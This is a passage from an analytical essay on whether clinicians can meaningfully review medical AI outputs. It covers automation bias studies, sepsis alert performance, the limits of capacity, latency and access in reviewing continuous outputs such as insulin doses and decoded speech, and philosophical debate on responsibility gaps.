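Clinicians can also judge a finding correctly and then act on the AI's opinion instead of their own. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists categorised breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they changed the recommended management to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. Endorsement there required more than checking the image, because the AI's estimate also influenced the management decision.

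### Drafted messages that went out with errors

Biro and colleagues tested a situation close to the fifty-message case in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit the drafts before "sending" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

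According to the epocrates summary, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts entirely unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Since at least 65% failed to do so but at most 45% of the drafts went out unedited, some physicians must have edited a draft and left its error in place. They may only have made the text friendlier. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the participants still considered the drafts safe.

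The study was a small simulation, and more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors. The physicians were reading about invented patients, so they had less reason to worry about the consequences and couldn't draw on years of knowing the patient.

Many clinicians ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The AI drafted a reply to every message, even though 80% of the messages received no response. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world pilots and reported that clinicians almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

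These professionals could evidently reject drafts, but low use doesn't show how carefully they checked the drafts they did use. Someone who ignores four drafts and sends the fifth after only a glance has not endorsed the one they sent.

### Does responsibility make clinicians check?

One argument for the advisory model is that people check more carefully when they must answer for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested a version of this claim. They recruited 105 licensed hospital physicians in China through an online platform in December 2025 and January 2026, and randomised them to four groups. Nine failed attention checks, which left 96, with 24 in each group.

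Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. In three of the groups, physicians first read a statement dividing responsibility between clinicians and the AI's developers. The statement assigned full responsibility to the physician in the "full responsibility" group and split it equally in the "equal responsibility" group. In the "dynamic responsibility" group, prompts about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no statement or prompts about responsibility.

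For every case, the physician gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it before seeing a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, a language model. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went straight on to the next case. If they differed, the physician could revise the answer, with a prompt suited to the group. The results were:

| Group | Final diagnostic accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
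|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Physicians in the control and full-responsibility groups got about six of the ten cases right, compared with five under equal responsibility and seven under dynamic responsibility. A smaller gap in the last column means physicians had a better sense of how often they were right. The dynamic group's accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal group's lower accuracy could have been due to chance (P = 0.07), but its poorer match between confidence and accuracy probably wasn't (P < 0.001).

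Telling physicians they were fully responsible made almost no difference to accuracy. This counts against the simple claim that responsibility makes clinicians check, though less strongly than it first appears. The confidence interval runs from 8.9 points worse to 9.8 points better, so the groups of 24 may have been too small to detect a useful effect. Physicians in the control group may also have assumed they were responsible, as they usually are, in which case the other group learned nothing new from the full-responsibility statement.

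More importantly, the physicians read a statement about responsibility on a screen, but they had no patients to injure and could not be sued or lose their licence. The trial therefore tested reminders about responsibility more than responsibility itself. Liu and Wu think their result contradicts the traditional legal doctrine of the physician as "captain of the ship". But that doctrine concerns who is held responsible for a team's mistakes, and there could be good reasons to keep it even if it never improved a diagnosis.

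The equal-responsibility result somewhat supports the opposite worry, that physicians relax when they share responsibility with a developer. Liu and Wu suggest this explanation but did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

It's also unclear what the physicians in the dynamic group did differently. They agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, which could mean they checked more carefully or deferred more. Liu and Wu don't report how accurate GPT-5.2 was on the ten cases. If it was usually right, deferring would have improved the results. But deference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the equal-responsibility group revised about as often and finished with the lowest accuracy. The dynamic group may have been better at choosing when to change its mind.

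The trial was open-label, so the physicians knew which responsibility arrangement they were under. Liu and Wu preregistered their plan on a general website before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor allowed this because the risk of bias appeared low, but advised readers to treat claims about the main outcomes with care. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might start ignoring the prompts over time.

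Because the physician moved on whenever the diagnoses matched, the design did nothing to encourage a second look when the physician and the AI had made the same mistake. Prompts triggered by disagreement can draw clinicians' attention to an output they already doubt, but not to a wrong output they agree with.

### Interfaces, training and explanations

A defender of the advisory model can reply that these failures come from poor tools and preparation, and that clinicians could endorse outputs properly if both were better. The dynamic prompts are one reason to take this reply seriously, and a second trial, in which physicians received wrong advice, is another.

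In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians trained in AI. Each assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and traffic-light colour that the researchers derived from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

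A red light can help a physician decide where to look. If it leads the physician to reread the blood results and find that they don't fit the recommended diagnosis, the physician has independent grounds for rejecting that diagnosis. A physician who rejects it just because the light is red is still relying on models, only three instead of one. If all three make the same mistake, the light may be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

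The evidence for training is weaker. Everyone in the 2025 trial in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its limits, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course reduced this effect. Experience in the medical task seems to help more reliably, as it did with mammograms and aneurysms. This makes sense because an experienced radiologist is better able to judge a mark independently than someone who mainly knows that AI can be wrong.

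Explanations are the most disputed remedy. Many models are too complex for anyone to follow how they reached an output, so developers add a second method that approximates the reasons afterwards. One example is a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the parts of an image that most influenced the result. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) sets out the case against these explanations before defending them. Cynthia Rudin, a leading critic, argues that such an explanation must be partly wrong, since one that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. She also objects that a saliency map shows only where a network is "looking". Other critics cite experiments in which explanations increased automation bias, or in which people trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones.

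Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, and that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either. They cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with saliency maps than with the model's predictions alone, partly because the radiologists were more likely to overrule wrong predictions.

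Their reply is largely right about endorsement, since a radiologist can judge a mark without knowing how the software produced it. A map that directs the radiologist to the right part of the image can help with that judgment even if it misrepresents the network. But the map is no help if the radiologist takes it as proof that the software produced the mark in a sound way.

The experimental results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when a saliency-based explanation was added, but the gain from the explanation wasn't statistically significant. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased output from language models greatly reduced the benefit to physicians, and adding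 the models' step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. The relevance and quality of explanations influenced that match, but three of the 11 studies also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

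In the largest recent experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with images. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The single diagnosis and the list did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

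Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the single diagnosis 30.6% of the time. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). The step-by-step format still had an advantage after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

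With the ranked list of five options, radiologists followed a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time when its explanation was also wrong. They did so even though a list, in principle and in the FDA's view, leaves more of the decision to the clinician than a single directive does.

Better interfaces can help clinicians meet the conditions, especially by showing them where to look, but they don't give clinicians the time to look. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) described an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI drafts with real replies and concluded that physicians might spend longer editing the drafts than writing their own. If so, a doctor who endorses all fifty replies may save no time, and a hospital that bought the software to save time has a reason to prefer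 the doctor who only signs them.

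## Why continuous outputs cannot each be endorsed

The doctor with fifty drafted replies could endorse them all by staying late, because no draft takes effect until somebody sends it. A risk score that updates all day and an insulin pump both keep producing outputs whether or not anyone has reviewed the earlier ones. Three separate limits stop people from endorsing every output of such systems. Capacity is the limit when the system produces more outputs than staff can examine. Latency is the limit when an output takes effect before anyone could finish examining it. Access is the limit when no expert has independent grounds for judging the output, however much time they have. Any one of these limits rules out endorsement, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

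### Capacity

The number of people a hospital would need to examine every output is:

load = patients × outputs per hour × hours per examination

The load must stay below the number of examiners on duty. Suppose software scores 24 patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a nurse needs one minute to examine each score, which is barely enough to open the patient's record, the load is 24 × 4 × 1/60, or 1.6. The ward needs the equivalent of 1.6 examiners working around the clock. That is about 269 hours a week, or nearly seven 40-hour jobs, excluding holiday cover.

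| System | Patients | Outputs per patient per hour | Time per examination | Examiners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score | 24 | 4 | 1 minute | 1.6 |
| Insulin controller | 24 | 12 | 1 minute | 4.8 |
| Speech decoder | 1 | 3,600 | 1 minute | 60 |
| Speech decoder | 1 | 3,600 | 1 second | 1 |

A system that gives insulin every five minutes delivers 288 doses a day. Examining each dose for one minute would take 4 hours and 48 minutes per patient. A speech decoder running at 60 words a minute produces a word every second, so examining each word for one minute would require 60 examiners working at once. One examiner could keep up by spending one second on each word, but would then have no time left to stop a word after judging it.

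*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses the same product of volume and time per item to analyse institutions such as patent offices, where AI makes it easy to submit more text. When the load exceeds capacity, reviewers must either skip some outputs or spend less time on each. A single nurse facing a load of 1.6 could examine 62.5% of the scores properly, or all of them for 37.5 seconds each. On the second option, Naito cites evidence that when promotion left patent examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

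Naito calculates that if the review load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. Naito makes an exception for AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls its caseload and may be able to keep up. This is reasonable for the radiologist's scans, but with continuous scores the load can rise without any extra patients. Replacing an hourly score with one every 15 minutes quadruples the load, as would adding three more hourly scores for other conditions.

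Capacity also depends on how long people can concentrate. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. If examiners on the ward worked alternate half-hours, it would need 3.2 posts instead of 1.6. Staying alert becomes harder as the software improves, because errors become rarer.

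### Latency

An examination can prevent harm only if it finishes in time. A sepsis score allows some time for one, since treatment doesn't change until a clinician acts, but clinicians are often busy elsewhere. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes TREWS, a sepsis system that generated 31,591 alerts at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation within an hour for 53% of the alerts, within three hours for 73%, and at some point for 89%. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* reports a small trial that stopped early, in which the median time to acknowledge an alert was 169 minutes if it appeared in the patient's record and 102 minutes if it went to a pager. The trial included only 48 alerts, so the difference may have been chance.

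An insulin controller on a five-minute cycle sets 12 doses an hour. Extra staff alone wouldn't make it possible to approve each one. If the pump delivers a dose immediately, even a specialist watching a single patient wouldn't have time to assess it first. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* raises a similar concern about closed-loop brain stimulators, in which a model's error can directly alter the therapy. It calls for human oversight that is more than a nominal approval step, but a clinician can't approve a pulse that the device has already delivered.

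### Access

A nurse can judge an insulin dose independently by taking a fingerprick sample, comparing it with the sensor's reading and working out a reasonable dose. The nurse can also check a sepsis score by examining the patient, but the evidence may be incomplete because an early warning is meant to come before the obvious signs. A nurse who finds nothing wrong may be looking at a false alarm or at a patient who will be very ill in six hours.

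Most of the clinicians Mingels and colleagues interviewed thought they lacked the technical expertise or resources to assess an AI system independently. Checking an individual output is a different problem, since a nurse can take a patient's temperature without knowing how the software works.

With decoded speech, only the user has independent grounds for judging whether the output is correct. Suppose a brain implant turns a paralysed man's attempt to say "water" into "daughter". "I want my daughter" is a sensible thing for a patient to say. The neurologist, the speech therapist and the engineer may all know that the decoder makes mistakes, but none of them knows what he was trying to say. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* warns that decoding errors could change the meaning of a sentence in this way and embarrass the patient. Someone could ask him whether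 he meant it, perhaps by having him look up for yes, but that person would only be recording his judgment.

### What staff and delay can buy

A hospital with too few examiners can hire more or set the software to produce fewer outputs. If review is too slow, the hospital can hold outputs until someone has examined them. A pump could hold each dose until a nurse approved it, but the patient's glucose would keep changing. After a ten-minute wait, the dose would be based on a reading two cycles old. At some point the delay does more harm than the errors that review would catch.

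More reviewers or more time would not help with the paralysed man's word, because ten speech therapists with ten minutes to think would still be guessing whether he meant "water" or "daughter".

*Balancing Innovation and Control*, an article on European AI law, concedes that it isn't always practical or necessary for a person to oversee every output, but still recommends that a person verify outputs in high-stakes uses such as diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. Insulin dosing is high-stakes, since too much insulin can kill. That makes it more desirable for a person to check each dose, but the check still takes just as long.

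A hospital could instead refuse to use a system whose outputs nobody can examine. Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*. They sort uses of language models by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could reverse it, and they exclude drug dosing and ventilator settings from routine use. That is sensible for general-purpose models with little evidence behind them, but harder to defend for a purpose-built insulin controller. Without the controller, the patient would still need insulin, and the doses would be decided by a person who makes a few dosing decisions a day and sleeps for part of the night.

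### From score to alert

Hospitals use sepsis scores even though nobody can examine every one. The best-known scores come from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and the current version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the current version and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

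Every 15 minutes, the model combines data such as the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and medication into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Each health system chooses a threshold, and an alert appears when a patient's score crosses it. Some hospitals then silence further alerts about that patient for several hours. Most scores never cross the threshold, so staff get no alert.

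The first version of Epic's sepsis model did badly in outside tests. At the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Epic had reported better figures, partly because it defined sepsis and its onset differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and wasn't clinically meaningful. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

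Wong and colleagues tested the current version at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients, and it outperformed the original at every site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The newest evaluation, a June 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues titled *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's general version, without local training, at three hospitals near Boston. In the last two studies, clinicians never saw the model's scores.

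| Evaluation | Hospital visits | Threshold | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 14 to 37, depending on the site | 60% (set in advance) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 9 | 82.4% | 11.4% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

Even these figures overstate the model's performance, because they treat a whole hospital visit as one prediction. A nurse responds to alerts one at a time and needs to know whether the patient is about to develop sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues therefore made a second calculation. For each hour of a stay, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours.

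They compared the two methods using the AUC, the chance that a case with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUC was 0.86 for whole visits and 0.62 for individual predictions. False alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

The 0.62 figure is probably too pessimistic for hospitals that train the model on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues also looked eight hours ahead from each prediction and found an AUC of 0.84, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that local calibration would have improved their result. False alerts remain common even with local tuning. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

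### The alert that never came

When a patient's score stays below the threshold, the absence of an alert is also an output, and usually nobody examines it. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, 399 of 1,049 patients with sepsis had no score of 25 or more in the eight hours before onset.

Low scores are nearly always right, which makes the wrong ones hard to find. Only about 1.5% of the visits that counted as negative in that study involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine roughly 69 of them to find one missed case.

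Sometimes a patient has no usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient hasn't yet had a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The 60% in the table applies to the remaining cases. At the University of Michigan, where the exclusions were highest, it amounts to about 42% of all sepsis cases.

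Even afterwards, it can be unclear whether a missing alert was a mistake, because the answer may depend on how the condition is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same records and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases.

### Alert thresholds

Examining only the scores that cross an alert threshold solves most of the capacity problem, but it leaves out some patients who have sepsis. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested another model on 2,387,482 hours of patient data, which produced alerts in 3,532 hospital stays. At one minute each, examining every hourly score would have taken nearly 40,000 hours, while examining one alert per stay would have taken 59. The alerts covered 388 of the 557 stays that involved sepsis. Someone who examined only alerts would have had no reason to look at the other 169.

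Lowering the threshold catches more of these patients but also produces more false alerts. At the threshold of 9 that Dutta and colleagues examined, staff would have had to evaluate about 42,000 visits in less than six months, and the model would still have missed about 1,000 cases of sepsis.

A fixed alert threshold does not keep clinicians' workload constant. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43% because the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

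Silencing repeat alerts reduces the work, and the 2026 validation at four health systems recommends it. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms blocked later alerts that would have come closer to when sepsis began. The simulation may overstate the harm, because a nurse who responded to the first alert might watch the patient more closely for the rest of the shift.

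These problems are not a reason for hospitals to turn the alerts off. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. TREWS produced proportionally fewer false alarms than Epic's model, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. To reduce false alarms, the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, which gave clinicians somewhat less warning.

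An alert can be useful even though nobody has endorsed the scores behind it. Whoever chose the threshold decided which scores would trigger an alert before seeing any of them. This is authorisation, which means approving a system to act within set limits without anyone examining each output.

### Random samples

A hospital could examine a random sample of outputs, as factories do with light bulbs. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are wrong. A 5% sample contains 500 outputs and, on average, 5 of the 100 errors, so about 95 errors go through without anyone seeing them.

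Five errors in a sample of 500 outputs give an estimated error rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. That may be precise enough for the hospital to detect a large rise in the error rate. But each of the 100 wrong outputs had only a 5% chance of being examined, and the examination may have taken place weeks after the patient received the output.

Sampling is especially useful for checking patients who triggered no alert, because the alerts themselves give no information about missed cases. *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department* reports on a system that raised 795 alerts in three months. The researchers checked a random sample of patients without alerts and found no sepsis. This is encouraging, but only a large sample can show that missed cases are rare. For example, finding no cases among 300 patients would still be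 compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 100 missed cases per 10,000 patients without alerts.

The estimate also assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they catch only three of five errors, they will put the rate at 0.6% instead of 1%. A reviewer of decoded speech would have the same difficulty with a random sample of sentences as with all of them, because a fluent sentence that the user never intended looks the same as an intended one.

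### Batch sign-off

Another proposal is for a clinician to approve a whole period's outputs together. At the end of a 12-hour night, a consultant might review the insulin controllers of 24 patients and sign for 3,456 doses. If the review takes ten minutes, the consultant spends about a sixth of a second on each dose.

In those ten minutes, the consultant could still learn from a graph that one patient's glucose fell too low at three every night, and could raise the target before the next evening. That would be a competent judgment about the controller's settings, but it would come too late to endorse the doses already given, because the consultant can no longer reject any of them.

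*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a general trade-off between approving each decision and reviewing overall performance. People who have to approve every decision start rubber-stamping them when there are too many. Reviewing overall performance covers far more decisions, but reviewers notice harm to individuals late. The paper suggests combining the methods, with a person approving individual decisions only when the stakes are high or the people affected are vulnerable. A hospital might do this by having a nurse confirm any unusually large dose, provided the pump can safely wait for confirmation.

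Signing for a batch can count as endorsement when the batch is small and hasn't yet taken effect. A pharmacist can check a week's tablets in one tray because they are all visible and the patient hasn't swallowed any. One signature for the 3,456 doses is a problem because it stands for thousands of examinations that nobody made, and the doses had already been given by the time of signing.

### A second model as checker

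If people can't examine every output, perhaps another model can. Scult and colleagues describe such an arrangement for an AI coach that patients of Grow Therapy, a US mental-health company, use between therapy sessions. The coach had held 352,649 conversations, which would take more than 29,000 hours to read at five minutes each.

While the coach is replying to a message, a second language model checks the message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis contacts and notifies the patient's therapist. A separate model later scores every conversation for safety and quality. Clinicians then review a selection that prioritizes safety events, oversamples poorly rated or unusually long conversations, and includes a random sample of unflagged ones as a baseline.

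The clinicians found problems in both the coach and its checker. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the coach sided too readily with clients in their conflicts with other people. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company, so the paper is partly the company's assessment of its own safeguards. Still, the examples show why a checker needs human reviewers who look beyond what it flags.

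Naito objects that a checker is also fallible and needs checking. A person who approves outputs because an unverified model passed them is certifying something nobody has reviewed. A hospital can partly address this objection by testing the checker on cases with known answers.

Suppose the hospital applies a tested checker to the same 10,000 outputs, and it flags 80 of the 100 errors along with 5% of the correct outputs. Staff then have to examine 575 outputs instead of 10,000, which at a minute each takes less than 10 hours instead of 167. If they recognise all the flagged errors in time, 20 of the 100 errors get through.

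This is a large improvement, and a hospital with a suitable checker should probably use it. But those 20 errors are among 9,425 outputs that nobody examined. The checker may also miss more errors in practice than in testing if it shares the first model's weaknesses.

For the paralysed man who meant "water", a second model could flag "daughter" as unlikely after a request for a drink. This might catch many decoding errors, but he would also have to confirm correctly decoded words when he changed the subject, since people often mean to say unlikely things.

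## Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

Suppose a checking model misses an error that then harms a patient. Nobody examined the output, so nobody endorsed it, and the usual reason for holding a clinician responsible doesn't apply. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is to blame, which would leave a responsibility gap. People may also make the opposite mistake and blame whoever was closest to the patient, even if that person had little control over the software.

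### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Operators learn what a complicated machine will do from its operating manual, and this knowledge gives them control over the machine and therefore responsibility for it.

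Matthias thinks this no longer works when machines learn. His argument, with one step he leaves mostly unstated, is:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With a learning system, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control a particular output well enough.
3. The system itself can't be to blame.
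4. So nobody is to blame for the harm that the output causes.

He spends most of the paper defending the claim about prediction and control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, so its makers can test it but can't read what it has learned. If the system also keeps learning while in use, its surroundings influence what it does, and some mistakes are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error.

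Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts adapt to the traffic. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lifts will eventually minimise the average wait, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this delay. Matthias also rejects statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't rule out a particular error.

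His medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without a senior pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. He considers having an expert verify each diagnosis, but points out that nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. He adds that supervision is impossible when a machine has information its operator lacks or works too fast for a person to control. Similar limits of access and latency rule out endorsing decoded words and insulin doses.

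The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after installation. If a company trains a model and then freezes it, the hospital can at least test the same model it will use. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) argue that gaps can also arise without any learning. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which no individual seems to deserve blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Software adds more contributors, including the developer, the data supplier and the staff who install updates.

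### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also divide the responsibility gap into four types. The doctor example in the table is theirs, and the other examples adapt theirs to hospitals.

| Gap | Who is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | No individual could have predicted or prevented a misdiagnosis |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons | A doctor can't explain to a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
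| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | A public hospital's supplier won't disclose how its triage program works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and act on a duty to prevent harm | A software manager considers only the technical benefits |

Matthias's argument is about culpability. Even if it succeeds, a patient might still get an explanation and compensation, and engineers would still have a duty to make the next version safer. An insurer could also compensate the patient without explaining what happened.

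Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to worry about gaps in culpability. People who can always avoid blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims may find it harder to get compensation. Injured people also want someone to be angry with, and if a responsibility gap leaves no suitable person, they may blame a scapegoat.

### Choosing an unpredictable system

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as two cases. If we can trace a machine's action to a responsible human, there is no gap. If we can't, nobody is a suitable target for blame, so the demand to blame someone is mistaken and there is still no gap.

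The second half of this argument is too hasty. When lightning injures someone, nobody is to blame, and the victim has not lost anyone who could have answered for the injury. But when software takes over a task from a nurse, the patient loses a person who could answer for mistakes, even if that loss may be worth accepting.

*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* reports the view that people who use AI help cause its results and should consider its opacity before using it. Human decisions can be opaque too, but a doctor influenced by a bias they don't know about is still accountable for the treatment.

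This reply exposes an ambiguity in Matthias's claim about knowledge. A hospital can't predict which patients a sepsis score will miss, but it can find out roughly how many. In the evaluation near Boston, Epic's model missed 38% of sepsis cases. A hospital that read those results and then stopped nurses from checking patients with low scores would know enough to be blameworthy for that decision. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its product without properly advertising the dangers.

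How far does responsibility for choosing a system extend? *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong. He defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

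Lang and colleagues argue that choosing to use the AI doesn't make the radiologist fully responsible, because causing a harm isn't enough to deserve blame for it and other people also contributed to this one. They suspect that people blame the radiologist by elimination, because the AI can't be blamed and he is the only human in the story. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, comes close to this reasoning. It describes responsibility as distributed among professionals, institutions, developers and others, but leaves the ultimate responsibility for care with health professionals and their institutions because an algorithm can't take responsibility. The software's inability to bear responsibility doesn't mean that a clinician can bear all of it.

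The reply about choosing a system is stronger in one way when outputs are continuous. Nobody decides whether to accept each insulin dose or hourly score, so the important human decisions are whether to use the system, how to set it and what to do if it fails. People can make those decisions carelessly, but if they make them carefully and the system then makes one of the errors everyone expected, the reply gives no grounds for blaming anyone for that error.

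### Accepting responsibility in advance

Lang and colleagues accept that some responsibility gaps are real and propose that people volunteer to fill them. They think opaque healthcare AI makes four duties hard to fulfil: anticipating errors, explaining outputs to patients, answering for harm, and preventing the same error from happening again. They propose that developers take on anticipating errors and preventing repeats, while clinicians and hospitals take on explaining outputs and answering for harm.

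Lang and colleagues argue that people should accept responsibility for something that isn't their fault because everyone involved chose to build, buy or use a system they knew to be opaque. They borrow the idea of "forced supererogation", a situation in which doing more than duty requires is especially praiseworthy, and failing to do it is wrong but not blameworthy. The radiologist would tell the patient that he had relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry. The hospital might help with the patient's financial losses even if it didn't regard the error as malpractice. The developer would study the error and try to improve the model.

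This would be much better for the patient than hearing that the AI made a mistake and nobody is responsible. But the radiologist would be apologizing for an output he still can't explain. A commitment is also a weak safeguard if nobody deserves blame for breaking it, especially when a company has a commercial reason to do so. Clinicians might also be more willing than companies to volunteer to take responsibility. Lang and colleagues don't want anyone to "take the rap" alone, but the radiologist will if he is the only one who keeps his side of the arrangement.

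They also consider whether an apology might invite a lawsuit. They reply that if the AI reduces errors overall, clinicians should face fewer claims. That may be true on average, but it would do little to reassure a radiologist who is sued.

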